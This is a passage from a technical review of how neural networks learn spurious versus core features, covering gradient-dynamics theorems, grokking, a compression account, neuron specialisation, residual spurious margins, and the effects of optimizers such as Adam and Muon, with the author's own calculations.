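The lemma also doesn't prove that the full network learns the core feature, because the reduced model's equation for the core weight treats an upper bound on core growth as an equality. An upper bound can prove that the network learns the core feature late, but not that it eventually learns it. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the full analysis open and suggest studying the limit of infinitely many neurons.

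### Networks in which the core feature catches up

The simulations offer more direct evidence. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained networks with 10 hidden units on 100-dimensional inputs, using 5,000 fresh examples per step. When ε was large enough, several neurons picked up the XOR feature around step 500, after about 2.5 million examples. The reduced model gives about 620 steps at ε = 0.1, including the initial climb, and a similar number at ε = 0.2 (own calculations), so its estimates are at least of the right order of magnitude.

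They tracked each group's average margin in networks with 50 hidden units. When ε was small, the minority margin became strongly negative. At larger values of ε, it recovered, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. They describe these simulations as preliminary evidence and do not report how much the results vary between runs.

The spurious weights in one of these runs first grew and then shrank, probably because the network was learning the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar instead suggest that the spurious weight overshoots its equilibrium and that its decline then gives the core feature an opportunity to grow. But their own lemma supports the first explanation. In the reduced model without a core feature, the spurious weight approaches √γ* steadily and never overshoots. When there is a core feature, its weight grows even while the spurious weight stays at √γ*,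 and the spurious weight falls only when the growing core weight changes the margins.

The networks of Qiu and colleagues had harder core features to learn, but they caught up even at q = 0.99, where the factor leaves only 4% of the core gradient. In the parity runs, once the network had fitted the spurious feature, it learned much more slowly with q above 0.9 than at lower values.

All of this evidence comes from online training. With a fixed training set, a network can memorise the minority examples, and their loss weights then shrink even if it hasn't learned the core feature. When Qiu and colleagues trained on 40,000 examples, a high q significantly worsened the final result. At q = 0.99, only about 400 of those would be minority examples (own calculation).

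Better initial weights can also help core learning overtake the spurious lead. Qiu and colleagues found that pre-trained image networks were less sensitive to both the complexity of the spurious feature and the strength of the correlation. They note that, on Waterbirds, networks starting from random weights fail to learn the core feature entirely. In the reduced model at ε = 0.05, raising the initial core weight from 0.001 to 0.1 shortens τ* from 27 to 10 (own calculation). This is only a rough illustration, because pre-training probably does more than enlarge one weight.

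### A theorem that seems to rule out catching up

LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem is that the network relies entirely on the spurious feature even after enough training to learn XOR alone. The theorem applies only if the minority fraction shrinks faster than 1/log(d) as the number of inputs d grows, and it describes the network only after a specific number of steps, at most of order log(d)/η. Given these restrictions, it need not contradict their simulations, though it seems to.

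The two restrictions are connected. At the end of the theorem's training period, the spurious margin is of order log(log(d)). The equilibrium margin γ* is about log(1/ε) when ε is small, which exceeds log(log(d)) exactly when ε is below 1/log(d). The assumption on ε therefore ensures that the spurious feature is still growing when the period ends (own deduction, ignoring constants). With a constant ε and a large enough d, the spurious feature would reach its equilibrium within the period, and the proof would no longer apply.

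The reduced model leads to the same conclusion about time. Before the core feature starts growing appreciably, its weight w₀ is at most about 1/√d, up to smaller factors, so log(1/w₀) is at least about ½·log(d). The crossing time is then of order log(d)/(ε·log(1/ε)). If ε stays constant as d grows, this is of the same order as the training period in the theorem. If ε shrinks towards zero, the crossing comes later and later relative to the end of that period (own calculation). The theorem therefore rules out a crossing during the training period but does not cover what happens afterwards.

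The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it is hard to say which case applies to a given dataset. If the constants are set to 1, the boundary 1/log(d) is about 0.22 for d = 100 and 0.14 for d = 1,000. ε = 0.1 would then count as large only for d above about 22,000 (own calculations). LaBonte and Muthukumar indeed use a run with d = 100 and ε = 0.1 to illustrate how the spurious feature suppresses the core one. In the reduced model, the crossing for that run occurs at roughly step 620. This may well be too early, because the model assumes the fastest core growth that the bound allows.

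### More data instead of more training

Late core learning can also depend on the size of the dataset. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a form of data compression. To transmit the labels of N examples, a sender first describes a model and then encodes the labels using the model's predictions. The total length is

L + N × (average loss in bits),

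where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The theory predicts that a trained network will use the features of the model with the shortest total.

A spurious model has a small L but a higher loss on every example, so its advantage disappears once N is large enough. The switch happens at

N = (L_core − L_spurious)/(loss_spurious − loss_core).

When the core feature is perfect, loss_core is zero, and the best spurious-only classifier has margin γ*. Its average loss is −q·log₂(q) − ε·log₂(ε), or 0.47 bits at q = 0.9 and 0.08 bits at q = 0.99. If the core model takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the switch happens at about 2,100 examples for q = 0.9, 12,400 for q = 0.99 and 87,700 for q = 0.999 (own calculations). A stronger correlation delays the switch to the core feature but does not prevent it, as with the crossing time.

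More data can also cause a switch away from the core feature. If the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, a more complex model may predict better by also using cues that hold only in the training environments. The theory predicts a switch to that model once there is enough data, so the core feature dominates only in a middle range of dataset sizes. This can't happen when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, as in most of the analyses of gradient descent, because no other model predicts better.

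Marty and colleagues tested both cases on coloured handwritten digits. The digit's shape was the core feature and its colour was a simple spurious one. The third feature, a small watermark, was hard to use because the network had to memorise many arbitrary patterns. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each feature. The predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976 across their configurations. The networks moved gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

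The predictions behind that impressive correlation rely on trained networks. To estimate L for a feature, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data where only that feature was informative, and added up the extra loss before the networks had learned it. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that the outcome of a competition between features follows from how quickly networks learn each one alone, but it doesn't explain why one feature takes more data to learn than another.

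The compression account differs from the gradient analyses mainly in that its N counts training examples, not steps. In online training the two increase together, so the accounts are hard to tell apart, but their predictions differ when the number of steps is fixed. Paren's transformer did worse on an 18-bit parity when it had more examples but the same number of steps. The compression account cannot explain this result because it assumes that training finds the best model for the data, whereas in the gradient analyses the network may not have trained for long enough.

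### Fast fitting and slow core learning

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) focuses on time. It studies grokking, a delay in generalisation in which a network reaches high training accuracy long before its test accuracy rises. In the paper's model, the core feature is a single weak coordinate equal to β_c·y. The other d coordinates, which the paper calls nuisance features, are Gaussian noise unrelated to the label. In a finite training set of n examples, nuisance features still correlate with the labels by chance, so a model can use them to fit part of the data.

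The model's output is u·v·x₁ + w·z, where x₁ is the core coordinate and z contains the nuisance features. Training minimises the squared loss. The nuisance weights w adjust quickly, while the core contribution C = β_c·u·v starts small and grows slowly because β_c is small. Once the nuisance weights have settled, and without weight decay, C approximately follows

dC/dt = 2β_c · (1 − d/n) · C · (1 − C).

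This is logistic growth, which is exponential at first and levels off at C = 1. The factor 1 − d/n is the share of the labels' variation that the nuisance features can't fit, and it limits the core feature's growth much as 4q(1 − q) does in the spurious setting.

In one of Gning and Dohmatob's experiments, n = 400, d = 360 and β_c = 0.01, so the initial growth rate is 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002. C has to reach about 0.83 for 95% test accuracy, which takes about 4,250 units of time from C = 0.001 and 5,400 from C = 0.0001 (own calculations from their formula). They confirmed that the delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/C, where C is the starting value. The crossing time τ* has the same form, the logarithm of a small starting value divided by a slow growth rate.

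If d exceeds n, the nuisance features can fit every training label, leaving no training error from which to learn the core feature, and test accuracy stays near chance. The same could happen to a network that memorises all its minority examples before it learns the core feature.

In this model, the core feature can catch up without weight decay, whereas several accounts of grokking attribute the late improvement to weight decay gradually shrinking the weights used for memorising. Too much weight decay prevents the core feature from catching up. With the numbers above, a weight decay of 0.0001 lowers the final value of C from 1 to 0.9, which is still enough for 95% accuracy, but 0.001 lowers it to zero (own calculations).

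When d is very close to n, test accuracy improves only some time after the network learns the core feature, because the nuisance weights are so large that they still disturb predictions when C is near 1.

This model is only a partial parallel to learning with spurious features. Nuisance features are unrelated to the label in the population, so with enough data they barely help fit the labels, and the factor 1 − d/n approaches 1. But a spurious feature stays predictive however much data there is, and the factor 4q(1 − q) does not improve with n. The core feature in this model is also a single coordinate that is slow to learn only because it is weak. XOR and higher parities are hard because the network has to find the right coordinates, a difficulty this model leaves out. Gning and Dohmatob name ReLU networks learning parities as the next case to study.

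## Separate core and spurious neurons, and why spurious features persist

In simulations, when the core feature catches up, the network learns it mostly in different neurons from those that already hold the spurious feature, and the spurious neurons keep much of their weight.

### Weight traces of single neurons

Qiu and colleagues tracked the input weights of neurons in their 100-unit networks, for the parities of degree 4 and 10 and the staircases of degree 7 and 14, with q = 0.9. They classified each neuron as spurious or core according to which coordinates had its larger weights late in training. On both tasks, almost all spurious neurons kept their weight concentrated on the spurious coordinates. Core neurons were those whose spurious weights had not risen sharply when the network learned the spurious feature, and their core weights grew gradually. A four-layer network trained on staircases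 showed the same division, with core neurons in one layer taking their input mainly from core neurons in the layer below.

The random starting signs may determine which neurons stay free. With the ±1 starting weights of the earlier gradient analysis, the push on a neuron's weight w_j for spurious coordinate j is mainly

a · (q − ½) · ξ_{s−1} · (product of the neuron's weights on the other spurious coordinates).

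Since every weight is ±1, the product in brackets equals w_j · P, where P is the product of all the neuron's spurious weights. The push is therefore w_j times a number that is the same for every spurious coordinate. If that number is positive, all the neuron's spurious weights grow in size at the first step, and if it is negative, they all shrink. Each case covers half of the neurons (own derivation). The networks in the experiments started from continuous random weights, so this derivation is only a guide to their behavior.

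When the spurious feature is a single coordinate, no neuron escapes this way, because training pushes each neuron's spurious weight toward the sign of its output weight, whatever the spurious weight's current sign. In their XOR model, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that every neuron's spurious weight soon takes the sign of its output weight and then outgrows the neuron's other components. This part of the proof also holds for constant ε.

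Yet in their 10-neuron simulations, the neurons with large core weights ended up with small spurious weights. The core group was larger when ε was larger. If the theorem describes such small networks, some neurons must have changed from spurious to core during training, which Qiu and colleagues rarely saw in their own networks.

### Why a spurious neuron stops learning the core feature

In Lemma 4, Qiu and colleagues offer an explanation for the division. They consider a neuron whose core weights are so small that only the spurious coordinates determine whether it is active, and they assume that the network's output is the sum of a spurious part, γ_s·f_s, and a core part, γ_c·f_c. Under these conditions, the neuron's core weights receive no gradient if the core feature is a parity of degree two or more.

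When the spurious coordinates are fixed at values that make the neuron active, the majority examples all have the same label and loss weight, and so do the minority examples. Within each group, a core coordinate x_j is still +1 in half of the examples and −1 in the other half, because the value of a parity is independent of any single coordinate. The examples' contributions to the gradient for w_j therefore cancel.

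The lemma requires the absolute core weights to add up to less than the absolute value of each spurious weight. This is not always enough to make a neuron's activation depend only on the spurious features. If a neuron has two spurious weights of 1 and no bias, their contributions cancel when the spurious inputs are (1, −1), so the core weights determine whether it is active. A suitable bias prevents this (own deduction).

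The argument does not extend to staircases. The first coordinate of the degree-14 staircase has a correlation of 0.21 with the label, so its gradient contributions do not cancel, and a spurious neuron keeps receiving core gradient (own deduction). Since neurons in the staircase networks also separated into core and spurious ones, Lemma 4 cannot be the whole explanation.

LaBonte and Muthukumar derive a more gradual version of this effect for XOR. Early in training, a neuron's core part grows at a rate proportional to the probability that the rest of its input is small enough for the core part to determine whether the neuron is active. Suppose the core part contributes up to 0.05 and the irrelevant coordinates add roughly Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Increasing the spurious weight from 0 to 1 then lowers this probability from about 13% to about 0.05%, so the core part grows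 about 250 times more slowly (own calculation).

Qiu and colleagues point out that a small network may never learn the core feature, because spurious neurons use up part of its capacity.

For XOR, the smallest ideal network that LaBonte and Muthukumar describe has four neurons, pointing along (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If one is missing, the network outputs zero on a quarter of the inputs. Suppose each core neuron is equally likely to take any of these directions and then keeps it. Ten core neurons have a 78% chance of covering all four directions, but if four of the ten are spurious, the remaining six have only a 38% chance. In a network of 50 neurons, 25 core neurons would almost certainly cover all four (own calculations).

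No one has proved that the two groups of neurons stay separate throughout training. Qiu and colleagues assume it in their analysis of later training and expect a proof to be particularly hard. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe their evidence for it as empirical. In both datasets, the core and spurious features occupy different input coordinates, which makes a clean division easier than it would be in a photograph.

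### An indirect test on images

In an image network, no input coordinate belongs to the bird or to the background, so a neuron's weights do not directly show what it has learned. Qiu and colleagues instead retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 networks twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. For each task, they counted the last-layer neurons whose new weights exceeded a small threshold. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and Domino, a dataset whose images each combine two pictures.

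| Dataset | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | In both groups | Expected in both by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Domino | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

They take the small overlap as a sign that the network has split into separate core and spurious neurons. But the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, and two randomly chosen groups of these sizes would overlap about as little, as the last column shows (own calculation). The counts show that each feature can be read from a small set of neurons, but not that training keeps the sets apart.

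Removing the shared neurons had little effect on Domino. On Waterbirds, removing them lowered the correlation with the core feature from 0.834 to 0.779, although only six of the 135 core neurons were shared. The evidence for separate groups is therefore much weaker for image networks than for Boolean networks.

### Decoded correlation

To measure which features a network's hidden layer contains, Qiu and colleagues use the decoded correlation, computed as follows at the end of each epoch:

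1. Take up to 2,000 examples from a validation set in which the majority and minority groups are equally large, and record the hidden layer's output on each.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the chosen feature, core or spurious, from these outputs.
3. Apply the regression to a second sample of the same size, and compute the correlation between its predictions and the feature.

A correlation of 1 means that every prediction is right, and 0 means that half are. The groups must be balanced because otherwise one feature could be used to predict the other. For example, with unbalanced groups and q = 0.9, a hidden layer that contained only the core feature would give a decoded spurious correlation of 0.8 (own calculation).

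The comparison with an untrained network also matters because a single coordinate can be read fairly well from a layer of random ReLU neurons. A high score for such a feature would therefore be weak evidence that the network learned it during training. A parity of degree 4 is much harder to read from 100 random neurons, so it makes a better test (own deduction).

In the parity experiments with degrees 4 and 10, when q was high, the decoded spurious correlation and the total weight of the spurious neurons stayed high long after the network had learned the core feature. This remained true when Qiu and colleagues added regularisation to the loss. When q was about 0.6, both fell as the network learned the core feature.

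The spurious feature also persisted in the output weights, which in one trained parity network averaged 0.97 for the spurious neurons and 1.53 for the core neurons. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data can therefore change the predictions considerably.

LaBonte and Muthukumar likewise found that their networks did not fully forget the spurious feature, even at large ε.

### The spurious margin that remains

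The network keeps using the spurious feature after learning the core one because the logistic loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. As long as the core margin is finite, using the spurious feature can lower the average loss by making the network more confident on the majority, even though it makes the network less confident on the minority.

Following Qiu and colleagues, suppose that the output is γ_s·f_s + γ_c·f_c. Majority examples then have margin γ_c + γ_s and minority examples γ_c − γ_s. With φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the average loss is

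−q·log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − q)·log φ(γ_c − γ_s).

Hold γ_c fixed and choose γ_s to minimise this. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q·g(γ_c + γ_s) = ε·g(γ_c − γ_s),

where g is the loss weight. The two groups must have equal total loss weight, as they did when the spurious feature stopped growing. With K = e^(γ_c), the solution is

e^(γ_s) = [(2q − 1) + √((2q − 1)² + 4qεK²)] / (2εK).

At γ_c = 0, this gives γ_s = log(q/ε), the equilibrium margin γ* from the previous section. For large K, the terms without K become negligible and e^(γ_s) tends to √(q/ε), so γ_s tends to ½·log(q/ε). The table gives the best spurious margin for several core margins (own calculations).

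| q | γ_c = 0 | γ_c = 1 | γ_c = 2 | γ_c = 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.57 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.65 | 2.92 | 2.39 | 2.30 |

The limit of γ_s is half its starting value because the ratio of a minority example's loss weight to a majority example's grows faster with γ_s at large positive margins. At q = 0.9, this ratio must be nine. When γ_c = 0, the ratio is e^(γ_s), so γ_s must be log 9. At large positive margins m, the loss weight is nearly e^(−m) and the ratio is nearly e^(2γ_s), so γ_s only has to be half of log 9.

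Qiu and colleagues write that γ_s tends to 0 as γ_c goes to infinity, but minimising their loss function gives a limit of half the log-odds of q (own derivation). At a core margin of 15, which they regard as a likely upper bound in practice, the best spurious margin for q = 0.9 is still 1.10. Their plot of the best spurious margin comes from the same minimisation. The nonzero limit also fits their conclusion that spurious weights tend to settle at significant values when q is high, even if the network has learned the core feature confidently.

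The benefit of having the best spurious margin γ_s vanishes as the core margin γ_c grows. At γ_c = 15 and q = 0.9, setting γ_s to zero would raise the loss by only about 0.0000001 (own calculation). Any spurious margin gives almost the same loss by then, so gradient descent changes it very little.

The remaining spurious margin does not necessarily cause mistakes on the training distribution. If γ_s is always at its best value, the network classifies minority examples correctly once γ_c exceeds ½·log(2q/ε − 1), or 1.42 at q = 0.9. But it stays less confident on them. At γ_c = 4, it gives the wrong label a probability of about 0.6% on majority examples and 5.3% on minority ones (own calculations).

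This derivation explains why spurious features persist at high q better than it explains why they fade at q = 0.6. The best margin falls by half in both cases. If a neuron's input and output weights shrink by the same factor, halving its contribution reduces each by only 29%, so the feature should still be readable. The feature may fade at q = 0.6 because the spurious weights are much smaller to begin with, so SGD noise can obscure them more easily (own deduction).

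The fall in the best margin may also help explain how neurons in the XOR networks change groups. While the spurious margin is above its best value, the gradient reduces every neuron's spurious weight at a rate roughly proportional to that neuron's output weight. A neuron whose core part is growing also has a growing output weight, so it would quickly lose a small spurious weight (own conjecture).

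### Slow decay in linear models

The same limit appears in a simpler model with no separate groups of neurons. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies a linear classifier w_c·x_c + w_s·x_s. In the paper's simplest dataset, the core feature x_c equals the label y, and the spurious feature x_s equals y with probability q and −y otherwise.

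The max-margin classifier, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap, gives the spurious feature no weight on this dataset for any q below 1. Gradient descent converges to that classifier if it runs forever. But when Nagarajan and colleagues trained on 2,048 examples, the spurious share of the weights seemed to level off well above zero, and was larger for higher q.

For the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, they solve the dynamics exactly. Starting from zero, and with very small steps, the weights at time t satisfy

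w_c + w_s = log(1 + 2qt)

w_c − w_s = log(1 + 2εt).

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result shows that w_s rises towards ½·log(q/ε). In a network that learned the spurious feature first, the spurious margin instead falls towards this limit.

The spurious weight w_s therefore never decays. It becomes less important only because the core weight w_c keeps growing, and that growth is slow (logarithmic). At q = 0.9, the ratio w_s/w_c is 0.26 at t = 100, 0.13 at t = 10,000 and 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. Halving the ratio requires roughly squaring the training time. At q = 0.6, the ratio is already 0.02 at t = 10,000 (own calculations from their formulas).

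Nagarajan and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds of order 1/log(t) for a broader class of linear problems with a perfect core feature. Both bounds increase with q and are zero at q = 0.5.

In the simplest dataset, the classifier predicts both groups correctly from the first step, so the residual weight matters only if the spurious feature changes at test time. At q = 0.9 and t = 10,000, a misleading spurious feature would have to be about eight times its training size to reverse a prediction (own calculation).

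To look for this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each training image, one whose spurious feature agreed with the label and one whose spurious feature disagreed. They then repeated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Repeating examples does not change which classifier has the widest margin, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature must come from the training dynamics. A fully connected network on handwritten digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both became more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than the same networks trained on balanced copies.

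On other data, the spurious weight can stay as large relative to the other weights no matter how long training continues. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more examples requires larger weights. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority and the core feature mainly for the few minority examples. The max-margin classifier does this because it has the smallest weights that reach a given margin.

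Let κ be the size of the core weights needed to fit the minority alone, divided by the size needed to fit all examples. By their theorem, if the spurious feature has size 1 and the required margin is 1, the spurious weight is at least 1 − 2√κ, which is 0.37 when κ = 0.1. Flipping the spurious feature would then lower an example's margin by at least 0.74 (own calculation), which is most of the required margin.

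## How the optimizer and the trainable weights change the outcome

The main theorems concern gradient descent or SGD, but researchers train most large networks with Adam. Momentum alone did not change the accuracies in Deng and colleagues' synthetic test. Switching to Adam, raising the learning rate or fixing some of the weights can change the outcome much more. In the experiments that followed training over time, networks still learned a simple spurious feature first, but they differed in how much of it they kept and how well they later learned the core feature.

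### Gradient steps and sign steps

Adam divides the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of its recent size. Without the running averages, only the gradient's sign remains, so every weight moves by η at each step, however small its gradient. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compare this sign-based rule with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

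The data are points in a plane, with two Gaussian clusters in the positive class and one in the negative class. In one setting, the positive clusters are centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the negative cluster at (−0.375, 0). A vertical line, which depends only on x₁, separates the classes fairly well. The best boundary also depends on x₂, and for tight clusters it is close to the bent line 2x₁ + |x₂| = 0.

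Under gradient flow, every neuron turns to (1, 0) if its output weight is positive and to (−1, 0) if it is negative, so the decision boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. With sign steps, neurons with negative output weights still turn to (−1, 0), but those with positive output weights turn to (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on which side of the x₁ axis they start. A wide network then predicts the positive class when 3x₁ + |x₂| is positive. This network classifies (−0.05, 0.3) as positive, as the best boundary does, while the gradient-flow network classifies it as negative.

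For a neuron with input weights (1, 0.1) and a positive output weight, and clusters with a standard deviation of 0.3, the second component of the average gradient is about 5% as large as the first. The neuron's second weight is 10% as large as its first, so each small gradient step turns the neuron further towards the x₁ axis. A sign step adds the same amount to both weights, which turns the neuron towards (1, 1) (own calculation).

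The proofs fix the output weights, assume infinite data and use a linear loss, −m, where m is the margin. With this loss, every example keeps a loss weight of 1 throughout training, so learning one feature can't reduce the gradient on another, and badly classified minority examples don't gain influence. The model also has no minority group, because both coordinates are as useful at test time as in training. The theorems therefore describe simple and complex parts of a core feature rather than a spurious feature.

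To include Adam's running averages in their analysis, Vasudeva and colleagues shrink each cluster to a single point. In this setting, even gradient descent leaves some neurons pointing away from the x₁ axis. For clusters with the proportions above, these neurons make up about 15% of the total with gradient descent and 30% with Adam (own calculation from their formulas).

As a result, accuracy on the cluster data rose only slightly, by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Training with batches of 50 also made Adam's boundary less bent than training on the full dataset did. This is expected, because noise makes the sign of a small gradient unreliable.

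The result of the sign rule also depends on how the features line up with the input coordinates, while gradient flow is unaffected by rotating the data. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.3, the gradient along the simple direction is always at least about three times as large as the gradient across it. If the clusters are rotated by 45 degrees, the sign rule therefore takes equal-sized steps in both coordinates, which move the weights along the simple direction, and it produces the same straight boundary as gradient flow (own calculation).

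### Sign steps when one feature is spurious

A small extension of the earlier linear model shows how sign steps could affect a spurious feature. One input coordinate is β_c·y and another is β_s·b. In the first steps of gradient descent, their contributions to the output grow in proportion to β_c² and (2q − 1)·β_s². With exact sign steps, both weights grow at the same rate, so the contributions are proportional to β_c and β_s (own derivation).

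| Setting | Spurious-to-core ratio, gradient descent | Spurious-to-core ratio, sign steps |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.95, β_s = 2β_c | 3.6 | 2 |
| q = 0.6, β_s = 1.5β_c | 0.45 | 1.5 |

Sign steps reduce the spurious feature's lead when the spurious correlation is strong. When it is weak, they can do harm by reversing the order of learning, putting the spurious feature ahead where gradient descent would have put the core feature ahead. This happens because the size of a sign step does not depend on the strength of the correlation.

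Later in training, rescaling the gradient should help the network learn the core feature. Once the network has fitted the spurious feature, the core gradient shrinks to 4q(1 − q) times its earlier size (about 0.04 at q = 0.99). Exact sign steps would not shrink. With noisy batches, Adam's average step is roughly proportional to the gradient's mean divided by its typical size, and this ratio shrinks only to the square root of that factor, about 0.2. Core learning would then slow down about 5-fold, compared with 25-fold without rescaling (own estimate, for a gradient dominated by noise).

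### Adam and SGD in experiments

Vasudeva and colleagues also trained three-layer networks of width 20 on Qiu and colleagues' Boolean data. The data had a degree-8 staircase as the core feature, a single coordinate as the spurious feature, 50 inputs and q = 0.9. They trained for 80,000 epochs on a fixed set of 10,000 examples and tuned the learning rate for each optimizer. The table gives averages over five random seeds, at the lowest training loss that both optimizers reached.

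| Optimizer | Test accuracy | Decoded core correlation | Decoded spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 89.6% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Adam | 97.9% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Adam did better than SGD with all four kinds of starting weights tested, although SGD's decoded core correlation reached 0.79 with one of them. The network learned the spurious feature early with both optimizers. With SGD, it then learned part of the core feature and kept the spurious one, while with Adam it soon lost most of the spurious feature. The persistence of spurious features described in the previous section may therefore depend partly on the optimizer.

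The experiment closest to the theory uses a two-layer network on handwritten digits. Every training image of a 0 has a red patch, and every training image of a 1 or 2 has a green one, so q = 1. When the researchers swapped the colours at test time, accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. The network trained with Adam learned more about the digits' shapes than the one trained with SGD, even though the training set had no counterexamples.

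On Domino images with q = 0.95, a ResNet-18 network reached a worst-group accuracy of 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised these to 71.0% and 84.7%. The hidden layer trained with Adam contained more of the core feature, but before retraining, the network's predictions still depended mostly on the spurious one.

The evidence from pre-trained networks is more mixed. Switching from SGD to Adam raised worst-group accuracy from 72.0% to 73.4% on Waterbirds and from 67.6% to 68.2% on CelebA, but both gains were smaller than the variation between runs. On two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, the gains were 13 and 26 points. However, SGD's average accuracy on CivilComments was also about 11 points lower, so SGD may simply have trained that network poorly.

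### Freezing the weights on irrelevant inputs

*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compares momentum SGD, Adam and Muon on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Muon rescales the update to a whole weight matrix to have roughly the same size in every direction. Only some of the paper's tasks contain a spurious feature.

| Task | What determines the label | Spurious feature in training |
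|---|---|---|
| Nuisance-heavy | weighted vote among products of one to four signs | none |
| Rare modes | product of two signs, with a different pair in each of three modes | matches the label 65% of the time |
| Votes | majority of 17 signs | matches the label 90% of the time |
| Mixed | weighted vote, as in the first task | matches the label 78% of the time within the relevant stage |
| Strict parity | product of 1 to 20 signs | none |

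The first four tasks use 3,124 inputs, 256 hidden units, 8,192 training examples and 100 epochs. Zhang and Liu used validation accuracy to choose a learning rate and a stopping point for each training condition. They selected the learning rates on two random seeds and report averages over three others.

In the nuisance-heavy task, 3,044 of the inputs are irrelevant to the label. The hardest stage consists of examples on which the simpler products nearly cancel, so a product of four signs decides the label. All three optimizers scored about 50% on these examples, as did 17 other optimizer configurations. Zhang and Liu then froze the first-layer weights attached to the irrelevant inputs at their random starting values, though the network still received those inputs.

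| Accuracy | Momentum SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest stage, ordinary training | 50.2% | 50.4% | 49.9% |
| Hardest stage, irrelevant inputs removed only at test time | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Hardest stage, weights frozen | 70.6% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Hardest stage, irrelevant inputs removed throughout | 83.1% | 79.7% | 72.8% |
| Rarest mode, ordinary training | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
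| Rarest mode, background weights frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |

Removing the irrelevant inputs after ordinary training did not help, so the damage happened during training. The network probably used chance correlations with the irrelevant inputs to memorise hard examples. The loss weights of those examples would then shrink before the network had learned the product of four signs, much as memorising minority examples can stop a network from learning the core feature. Zhang and Liu do not settle on a mechanism, since irrelevant inputs can also affect which neurons are active.

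Freezing also reduced the number of trainable weights from 800,514 to 21,250, which might help by itself. Freezing only the weights on pure background noise left about 103,000 trainable (own calculation), and accuracy stayed near 50%, so a large reduction is not always enough. A control with 21,250 trainable weights in other places would show whether the smaller number is enough by itself.

In the rare-modes task, Muon beat momentum SGD by 12 points on the rarest mode, but by only about one point overall. Freezing the background weights shrank the rarest-mode gap by 12 to 13 points in each of the three seeds, leaving Muon 0.5 points behind, even though the spurious feature was still present and trainable. Muon's advantage therefore depended on how the networks adapted to background noise, and the other two optimizers were not inherently unable to learn the rare pattern.

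The votes task is the most direct test of spurious reliance, and neither Adam nor Muon reduced that reliance much compared with momentum SGD. When the spurious feature disagreed with the label, accuracy was 35.7% with momentum SGD, 38.3% with Adam and 24.7% with Muon. Removing the spurious feature from training raised overall accuracy from between 62% and 67% to about 80% for all three. Adam's overall accuracy was only 0.3 points higher than momentum SGD's, and which of the two did better varied between seeds. The core feature in this task is a majority vote, which a linear function can compute, so a bias towards more complex boundaries helps little.

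Freezing may not always be possible or sufficient. Zhang and Liu knew which inputs were irrelevant because they had generated the data. In the mixed task, even removing every input except those that determine the label left the hardest stage at 51% to 52%.

### Parities without a spurious feature

The strict parity scan tests whether the optimizers differ when the data contain no distracting features. Each task has 32 inputs that carry noisy copies of the signs. The network has 64 hidden units and trains on 8,192 examples for 200 epochs. Unlike in the other tasks, Zhang and Liu used the same three seeds to choose learning rates and to report test results. The last column gives the accuracy an ideal predictor could reach despite the noise.

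| Degree | Momentum SGD | Adam | Muon | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| 9 | 92.0% | 89.5% | 84.6% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 84.8% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 99.8% |
| 11 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 52.3% | 99.7% |
| 12 | 52.9% | 51.9% | 49.9% | 99.5% |

All three optimizers learned the low degrees almost perfectly and scored at chance from degree 13 up. Their results differed only at degrees 9 to 11, where momentum SGD did best. Higher degrees were harder for every optimizer, as the gradient analysis of parities predicts, although the signal for each sign also weakens as the degree rises.

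Muon's position is uncertain because, for every degree from 7 to 12, it did best at the lowest learning rate tested, and a lower rate might have done better. At degree 11, momentum SGD reached its best validation results near the end of training, so it might have improved with more epochs.

Adam's success on the Boolean staircase is compatible with its weaker result here. Adam rescales gradients, which can strengthen the small but reliable gradients of a staircase. For a high-degree parity, sampling noise can determine the sign of the initial gradient, and rescaling then strengthens the noise too (own explanation).

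### Large learning rates

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks to 100% training accuracy at many learning rates and tested them on data where the spurious correlation was absent. The networks differed in how much they relied on the spurious feature, so a larger learning rate does more than speed up training.

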